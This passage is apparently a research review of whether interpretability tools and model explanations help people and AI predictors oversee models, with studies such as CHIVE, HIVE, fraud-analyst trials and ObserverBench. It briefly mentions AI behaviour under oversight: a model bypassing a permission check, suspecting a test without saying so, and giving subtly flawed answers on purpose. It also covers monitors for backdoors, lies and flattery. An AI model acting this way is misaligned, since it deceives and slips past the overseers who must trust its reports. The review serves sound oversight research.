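Participants can learn something true about a model and still predict its behaviour badly, as Arora and colleagues showed with 173 people and two models built to detect fake hotel reviews. During training, participants could edit a review and watch the model's prediction, its confidence and the highlighted words change as they typed. Each participant made about 225 such queries. None of the explanations clearly improved their predictions on new reviews, even for a simple linear model, which researchers usually regard as easy to interpret. Participants without explanations predicted the linear model's output correctly 53% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw its word weights.

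The researchers also asked participants to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its original verdict. For one form of help, they trained a linear model to imitate BERT, the more complex of the two detectors, and listed the 20 words it associated most strongly with each verdict. Participants who had seen this list and the matching highlights during training reversed BERT's verdict on 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for participants who saw no explanations. The first group was no better at predicting BERT's verdicts (56% accuracy against 57%).

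Knowing that certain words push a model towards "fake" is enough to manipulate it, but predicting its output requires weighing all the words in the review together. A null result in a prediction test therefore doesn't prove that the explanation was uninformative. The most useful explanation came from a black-box tool, since the imitation needed only BERT's outputs. LIME and Anchor are also black-box tools, so the early studies are only partly about evidence from inside the model.

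### Predicting an error without noticing it

When a prediction test shows a gain, the explanations gave people usable information about the model's behaviour. But the test counts a prediction as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Someone who has learned that a classifier looks for snow will correctly predict that it labels a husky in a snowy field "wolf". She may also notice the mistake, because she can recognise a husky. In the leaf example, a non-expert could predict the classifier's outputs perfectly without ever knowing which were wrong.

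*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested separately whether people could identify a classifier's prediction and whether they could identify the correct answer. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and four heatmaps, one for each of four unnamed species. They chose the heatmap they thought belonged to the classifier's prediction and the one they thought belonged to the correct species. When the classifier was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM's heatmaps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25% for each.

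In another part of the study, participants saw one prediction at a time with its heatmap and judged whether it was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They had no group without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may not have caused participants to accept so many incorrect predictions.

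Explanations can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers a counterfactual test on GPT-4, using the model's explanations of its own answers. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation contained a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. These explanations were model outputs rather than internal evidence, but the result is relevant to any tool that reports in fluent English.

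For an overseer, this combination could be worse than no explanation, because she might stop checking sooner. Prediction tests also don't measure the decisions an overseer makes. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues count forward prediction among the unrealistic tasks that evaluators use in place of real work. They found no benefit from explanations when professional fraud analysts reviewed actual transactions.

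## Asking AI systems to predict a model's behaviour

Experimenters can also give the prediction test to a language model. A model can read thousands of transcripts, so experimenters can look for effects that a study of 32 students would miss. AI agents also now carry out some audits themselves, so a language model may be the overseer whose performance matters.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the counterfactual test to language models that explain their answers in prose. An explanation has what the paper calls counterfactual simulatability if it lets a reader infer how the model would answer related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", that answer is correct, but the explanation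 has misled the reader about how the model works.

For each explanation, a language model writes several related questions. The reader works out which answer the explanation implies for each, using common sense where needed, and sets aside any question that the explanation does not settle. Two measures then describe the explanation:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matches the reader's inference

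generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

For example, suppose the related questions ask whether sparrows, owls, geese, penguins and bats can fly. The reader sets aside the bat question because bats are not birds. The model answers "yes" for the first three and "no" for penguins, so precision is 75%. One of the paper's similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring filler such as "can". Each pair shares one word, "fly", out of three, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. An explanation that also covered questions about nests and eggs would score higher on generality.

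On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but denied that it was hard to find pork belly there. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (about 0.02), although raters agreed with one another reasonably well (about 0.38). This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal had that explanations people like may not help them predict the model's behaviour.

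However, Hong and Roth note that Chen and colleagues ran the prediction step only once, with the explanation in view, so the 80% precision doesn't show how much the explanations improved the predictions.

The study helped justify using automated predictors. GPT-4's inferences agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of people for their second task.

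### Finding behaviours and their causes

A realistic counterfactual test needs many odd things that a model does, each paired with edits that do or do not stop it. Because such pairs are laborious to produce, experimenters have usually planted a hint in the prompt and asked whether it swayed the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search instead. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

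1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single reply.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit the target answers 30 more times, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every reply.
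4. **Verify.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline discards poorly supported cases.

One prompt was a request for Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two operations give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, as if max were the upper limit, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies. The investigator tried several edits to find out why.

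| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the error, out of 30 | Change in percentage points | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 | −83 | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 17 | −30 | None |
| Add a comment on what each one does | 22 | −13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 28 | +7 | False |

The names had misled the model, and even a comment explaining the arithmetic barely helped.

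CHIVE turns such experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude anything in between. This gap makes noise less likely to cause a wrong label, since with 30 replies with the edit and 30 without it, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims look plausible because the investigator considered each of those edits promising enough to test.

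Three filters, all run by language models, then remove unsuitable claims. The first requires a concrete mechanism, which excludes cases such as a story whose hero changes from Sarah to Anna after any small edit. In the second, an agent repeats the edit from its description and checks that the result holds. The third removes claims whose edits changed more than one thing. For Gemma-3-27B, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

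Karvonen and colleagues take all their labels from measured changes in behaviour. They do not use the investigator's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### The same predictor with and without tools

In the main experiment's transcript-only baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and a claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, the same model could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It chose which part of the transcript to examine and, for the oracle, what to ask.

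The tools could only read the target's activations. This is reasonable, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and one that could change the activations would come close to doing so. But the restriction also means the study provides no evidence about steering or other methods that intervene on the model.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true claims get 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving every probability would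 not change it.

None of the tools helped. The table shows the AUROC on the 1,294 Gemma claims for Opus 4.8 and for two other predictors that repeated the test.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
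| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

For Opus 4.8, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of words the predictor could examine in each call. The difference from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Gemini's score, by contrast, fell sharply with two of the tools.

The result held for a second target, Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and for the full set of Gemma claims before filtering. It also did not change after an overnight run in which another Claude model tried to improve the prompts and settings. On the reasoning data, the tools failed to beat the transcript-only predictor even on claims where it was unsure, so the failure was not due to the baseline being too strong.

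This null result is much stronger than those from the human studies. An AUROC from about 1,300 claims has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, and comparing conditions on the same claims should narrow it further, so the study would very probably have detected a gain of 0.05. The result is also more credible because the team had good reason to hope for a different one. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles, and several of his co-authors helped to develop natural-language autoencoders.

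### What the predictors did with the tools

These predictors showed no uplift even though they used their tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 reversed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than 80% of these reversals were to "this edit will have no effect", so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, but no better at identifying which edits had one.

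The autoencoder's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. In the randomNum case, the autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would not matter and lowered its probability for the claim that it would from 0.56 to 0.32, although the claim was true. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

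The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely linked the two. A judge model read the autoencoder descriptions that the predictor had requested for 479 true claims, and in three cases (0.6%) found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. The figure was still only 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions for every word in the transcript, so poor choices by the predictor do not explain the low rate.

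Weaker hints were more common. The judge found at least one in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the hints carried some information. But when Karvonen and colleagues added the hint rates to the transcript-only prediction, AUROC rose by only 0.001. In the decision-theoretic framework, the problem seems to be that the tool repeats what the overseer can already see, rather than that the overseer is failing to use new information. However, the judge's hint rate is a crude summary of many paragraphs, and Karvonen and colleagues analysed only one of the three tools this way. They also don't know the best score a predictor could have achieved, since some edits may have effects that nobody could foresee without trying them.

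The experiment does not show why the causal statements are missing. The link may depend on the target's weights, in which case no reading of its activations could reveal it. Or it may be present in the activations, and a better tool or better training could reveal it.

### A question anyone could answer by running the edit

Karvonen and colleagues accept that a high score on their task has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can query the target can try the edit. They argue that this limitation is hard to avoid in tests of behavioural explanations, because the experimenter has to run the edit to grade the prediction. Overseers most need interpretability tools for questions they can't check this way. For example, Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, to investigate whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Testing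 a tool on checkable questions of the same form can at least show whether it is reliable enough to trust on questions that can't be checked.

The team's forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, extends the argument to claims about what a model believed. For example, a system card may report that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The post recommends treating causal conclusions from these tools as only suggestive. It also notes that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

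The defence is persuasive, but the task favours the transcript in two ways. Every cause in the dataset is an editable part of the prompt, so the baseline predictor can always see it. The investigator also chose its edits without interpretability tools, so the dataset contains only causes that a language model could think of by reading. A tool would get no credit for revealing any other kind of cause.

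Some of the causes were still hard to spot. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its visible reasoning referred to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it only four times. In a comment on the post, co-author Samuel Marks writes that a tool might have helped here by flagging the show's position as unusually prominent. He considers the setting a fair test, and the results lowered his opinion of the tools. But he sees a stronger case for them where outputs are of little help, such as when a model knowingly gives answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

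The null result therefore provides little evidence about hidden knowledge of that kind. It is more direct evidence against a common use of these tools, where an overseer has already noticed an odd reply and wants to know which part of the prompt produced it.

### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

Defenders of interpretability tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which the overseer then tests by other means. On this view, CHIVE measures the wrong skill, because the predictor is given a hypothesis and has to judge whether it is correct.

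Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four case studies from the natural-language autoencoder paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the autoencoder helped to trace the problem to training examples with translated English prompts but untranslated replies. The other cases involved a model that ignored a faulty calculator, one that planned its rhymes ahead, and one that kept repeating a wrong answer its own reasoning had refuted. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without its cause to two Claude models trained before the autoencoder paper appeared, and asked for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times for each model and case.

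| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: cause among first three guesses | Opus 4.5: cause among first three guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replying in Russian | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning rhymes ahead | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating the wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If a model can guess the cause of a behaviour from a one-paragraph description, an interpretability tool was not needed to suggest it. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. Identifying the right hypothesis among those guesses is then harder than generating it, and CHIVE measures that skill.

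This is a useful challenge, but four cases are a small sample. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes already, so they may have unintentionally emphasised the details that mattered. In addition, the test starts after somebody has noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues agree that a tool could still be valuable for scanning many transcripts for anything strange, or for suggesting what an experimenter has trained into a model.

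### Explanations that did improve predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found the opposite using a different kind of evidence. They tested whether a model's own explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's next answer. The 18 target models included members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each made yes-or-no judgements about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, or chose between two outcomes in a moral dilemma.

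For most of the tasks, the study uses another real record from the same dataset as the counterfactual, rather than an invented edit. The two records differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five smaller models predict the target's answer to the new record with and without the target's explanation. The predictions made without the explanation provide a baseline, which the work of Chen and colleagues lacked.

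Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.2 points, or about 36% of the 28.8 points available. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37% and was reliably above zero for every model. Average NSG differed widely between tasks, from 43% on diabetes records to 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from some smaller models made predictions worse.

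Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation on 5% to 15% of the items, depending on the target model. Mayne and colleagues call these cases highly misleading, although they did not require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation.

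Predictors might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models. The difference was consistent across all five families, and they present it as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that no outsider has. But explanations from other models still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was how a competent model tends to justify such an answer.

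Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CHIVE claims, each about itself and about the other. Training helped, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other could. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a clear advantage for a copy of Qwen3.6-27B trained to answer questions about the original's behaviour, partly on data made with the CHIVE method. On tasks such as detecting lies and flattery, the copy's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data. Those two also did worse than an outside model that read the transcripts without such training (0.828). They may have learned poorly from the data, which would exaggerate the advantage of sharing weights.

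### Why the two results can both hold

The results of Karvonen and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues do not contradict each other, because a self-explanation is part of a model's output, while the CHIVE tools report on its activations. This distinction cannot fully explain the different results, however, because Karvonen and colleagues also gave self-explanations to five predictors on CHIVE claims, and those from untrained models produced no uplift.

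The difference between the tasks probably matters more. A patient profile has a handful of named fields, the explanation lists the ones that affected the model's output, and the counterfactual changes one or two fields, so a reader can apply the explanation almost mechanically. CHIVE selects for surprising behaviour, often mistakes, in long and untidy prompts. A model is unlikely to explain a mistake well if it has not detected it, and even a reasonable explanation may not cover the particular edit in the claim.

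Mayne and colleagues' predictors also had more to gain from explanations. The three weakest were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations and improved by 11 or 12 percentage points with them. The two strongest started at 78% and 79% and improved by only about five points. Opus 4.8 is more capable than any of them and may get most of the useful information in an explanation from the transcript itself.

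Part of the predictors' improvement came from correcting a bias towards expecting change. Without explanations, they expected the target to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it did not. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. The CHIVE tools also pushed their predictor towards expecting no change, but that predictor had no such bias to correct, since it was already about equally accurate on true and false claims.

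Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. The resulting explanations improved predictions by weak models but worsened predictions by strong ones. The explanations confidently named specific edits but were often wrong, and the strong models had been predicting well without them.

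## When success on a stand-in task fails to carry over

Overseers rarely need to predict a model's next output. Prediction is a proxy task that stands in for decisions such as whether to accept an answer or release a model. A tool that improves predictions may improve those decisions too, but only an experiment that measures both can show this. A few studies have measured both, mostly with simple models and everyday judgements, and the two measures often gave different results.

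### Judging the fat in a meal

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison, using the same 24 photographs of meals in a stand-in task and a decision task. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate.

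The AI's explanations were either inductive or deductive. Inductive explanations showed four other meals that the AI treated as similar, and the viewer had to work out what they had in common. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either style could expose a mistake. For example, one list included avocado and bacon for a plate that held apples and beets.

In the stand-in task, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, another 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations got one style for half the meals and the other for the rest.

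| Measure | Stand-in, inductive | Stand-in, deductive | Decision, inductive | Decision, deductive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the inductive explanations, while those who made decisions trusted and preferred the deductive ones. But the decision-makers overruled wrong recommendations more often when the explanation was inductive. A designer who relied on their ratings would therefore have chosen the style that left more errors uncorrected. Accuracy on the stand-in task would not have revealed this problem, since it was 64% for both styles overall and almost equal when the AI was wrong.

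The reversal is clearer in the ratings than in performance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles in the decision task either. The 15-point gap covers only cases where the AI was wrong, and each participant saw just three of these per style. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

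The team attributes the reversal to attention. Participants in the stand-in task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they rated the deductive style as slightly more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). Participants in the decision task could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and the team suspects many did so when the explanation was a list of ingredients. This account is plausible, but the team did not measure attention, and the tasks also differed in pay and in whether participants knew the true fat content.

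A small follow-up offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the inductive explanations, as participants in the stand-in task had. Talking may have made them examine explanations they would otherwise have skipped. Eight out of 11 is weak evidence, but asking overseers to think aloud may change how they use a tool.

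The explanations helped somewhat. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. However, someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar result by pooling 370 effect sizes, which MIT Sloan traces to 106 experiments, comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and MIT Sloan reports that they often fell short on decision-making tasks. Comparing a combination with the better of the two is a stricter test than measuring oversight uplift, because a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than the person alone, as it did with the meals. Beating the AI matters when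 the AI could do the job by itself, but an overseer's job may be to judge that AI.

### Predicting a price and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured prediction and decision quality in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

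The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Ten of the 12 test apartments were ordinary. Another, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives it a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. This is far too high because the formula does not account for how little a third bathroom adds to the value of a one-bedroom home.

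Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than participants who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On average, participants would have made better estimates by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not (p = 0.003). Calculated from the published test statistics, the difference was roughly $37,000, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but it goes against the common expectation that transparency helps people catch mistakes. The groups did not differ significantly on a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model valued at $1.19 million although it had sold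 for $649,000.

The prediction test would have led to a misleading recommendation here because it scores participants on how closely they agree with the model. On ordinary apartments, participants who agree with the model are usually right, so an experiment without unusual cases would not have revealed the problem.

The other three experiments help explain why transparency hurt. In the second, 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the pattern was the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and the groups then corrected its mistakes about equally well.

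Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people may have anchored, staying near a figure they already had in mind. Participants who could work out the model's inflated prediction had just written it down before giving their own estimates. Participants without the formula often assumed that the model had allowed for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower figure, which may then have moved their own estimates in the right direction. If anchoring was the cause, being good at the stand-in task would itself have led to worse decisions.

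The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which participants predicted the model's output. Those who saw the formula still corrected less, so anchoring on their own predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the formula made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the formula had distracted participants from the apartment itself.

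### The same analysts with a different task and metric

Neither study had experts make decisions from their own work. Amarasinghe and colleagues classify the meal study as one whose participants lack expertise and the apartment study as one with a simplified task. They set four requirements for testing a tool's practical value: the real task with the measures of success used in practice, real data, expert users, and a comparison that can isolate the explanation's contribution.

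To meet these, they revised an experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021), in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed orders from an online retailer. That experiment had found that explanations of a fraud model's risk score made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods, but brought the task and the scoring closer to the analysts' normal work:

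- In the original experiment, half of the orders were fraudulent. The new one used the actual rate of 15%.
- Analysts could originally only approve or decline an order. In the new experiment, they could also escalate it to a senior colleague.
- The original experiment scored accuracy. The new one calculated dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions.

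The regret formula assigns different costs to different errors. With the values the team chose after consulting the analysts, declining a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80, because it may lose the sale and the customer. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

All three explanation methods listed the features that most affected the score. One placebo condition listed randomly chosen features, and a second listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

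| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and fraud score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP explanations | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanations | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME explanations | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
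| With random explanations | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant explanations | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

The fraud score raised accuracy by almost six points but made no significant difference to regret. Analysts declined fewer legitimate orders with it but caught no more fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive error. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because someone who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table.

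Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. Analysts still said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with explanations. In interviews, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for an interface that would direct them to the relevant details.

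The change of metric explains why the fraud score looks less useful than its accuracy suggests, but not why the benefit of explanations disappeared, because explanations did not raise accuracy in the new experiment either. The team changed the fraud rate, the available actions and the sample size together, so it is unclear which change mattered, and the original gain may have been partly due to chance.

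The new null result is not very precise. Only about 75 of the 500 orders in each condition were fraudulent, so even a fall from 49% to 38% in the share caught was not significant. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons. The study gives no reason to use these explanations, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

### An accurate estimate and a poor decision

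*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) replaces the person with a fixed rule that turns an estimate from a model's internals into an action, so human misuse of the tool cannot explain a poor decision. The benchmark scores the estimate and the action separately.

In one task, an AI assistant receives requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files. Half of the 768 test requests go beyond what the user has authorised. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores each request, and a rule blocks the highest-scoring 10% and escalates the next 10%. An unauthorised deletion counts as worse than an unauthorised read.

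The probe separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the average loss was 3.334. When Erramilli multiplied the probe's score by the severity of the requested action, AUROC fell to 0.954 but the loss also fell, to 2.155. A score based only on the requested action, without regard to authorisation, had a loss of 3.176, slightly better than the perfect classifier. Half of the requests were violations and the rule could act on only a fifth of them, so the score also had to identify which violations would do the most harm.

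The internal evidence was also unnecessary. Multiplying the model's output preference for "block" over "allow" by severity gave a loss of 1.744, and the best possible loss was 1.740. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the main results, but the gap between this result and the probe's is large enough to make the probe hard to justify for anyone who can read the output scores.

An estimate can also be accurate on average and still lead to bad choices. In another task, the rule must weaken GPT-2's preference for a correct answer by a target amount, t, by switching off some of its attention heads (the components that move information between words). It applies the same choice of heads, m, to every prompt. If μ(m) is the average effect of that choice, the loss is

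loss(m) = |μ(m) − t| + J(m)

where J(m) is the extra loss that arises because the effect varies between prompts. Suppose the target is a reduction of 1. One choice of heads reduces the preference by exactly 1 on every prompt and has no loss. Another alternates between 0 and 2, so its average is also 1, but it misses the target by 1 every time.

A more sophisticated estimator reduced the error in predicted average effects by 18.8%, but reduced the loss from its choices by only 0.1%. Even choosing by the exact averages would have found the best option in just three of 30 cases. Erramilli then trained an estimator to predict the loss. On new prompts, its choices had 18.5% less loss than those of an estimator trained on averages, although the average effects of its choices were further from the target.

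Metrics can rank monitors differently even when all errors are equally serious. AUROC averages over a whole ranking, but an auditor who can check only 2% of cases depends on the top of it. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, monitors looked for programs with hidden backdoors. A score that the model gave when prompted had a slightly higher AUROC than a simple text classifier (0.876 against 0.868), but it missed an average of 12.2 backdoors, while the classifier missed 9.1. CHIVE also scores its predictors by AUROC, so its results do not directly show how well an audit would work.

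These experiments show that an accurate estimate can be the wrong one to base a decision on. They provide no evidence about how a person or an AI agent would use the estimates, because the rule always responds to them in the same way.

### What would validate a stand-in

There is still a strong practical case for stand-in tasks. Buçinca and colleagues accept that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and could slow the field down, and they call for cheap tests that predict real outcomes. The fraud study used every analyst available for the work, and their 3,500 decisions yielded only rough estimates. Developers could not repeat a study like this for each version of a tool.

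A stand-in test that takes little effort can be useful even if it doesn't measure uplift accurately. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate tools, four of which would help overseers. A stand-in test passes three of the four useful tools and four of the 16 useless ones. The developer then needs seven full experiments instead of 20, but loses one useful tool. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the developer treats a pass only as a reason for further testing.

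The main risk of such a filter is rejecting useful tools. Arora and colleagues' word list, for example, would have failed a prediction test even though it helped people change a model's verdict. In the meal experiment, results on the stand-in task would have given no reason to choose inductive explanations, even though they worked better when the AI was wrong. Filters can also pass tools that don't help, as the tool-to-agent gap shows.

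Several design changes would make a stand-in task more likely to predict real performance, and ratings of trust or preference can't replace them. Participants should be free to ignore the tool if overseers could ignore it in practice. They should be scored against the right answer rather than the target model's answer, and the test should include enough of the target's mistakes to measure how often people catch them. The frequency of problems and the relative severity of different errors should match the real task. If the overseer can act on only a few cases, participants should have the same limit.

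Even a carefully designed stand-in needs evidence that its results agree with those of the real task. Researchers could test several tools on both tasks and check whether the tools that do better on the stand-in also produce more uplift on the real one. Two tools are too few, because a worthless stand-in would still rank them correctly half the time. Five tools can be ranked in 120 ways, so complete agreement would be much less likely to happen by chance. Some of the tools should be ones the researchers did not use when designing the stand-in.

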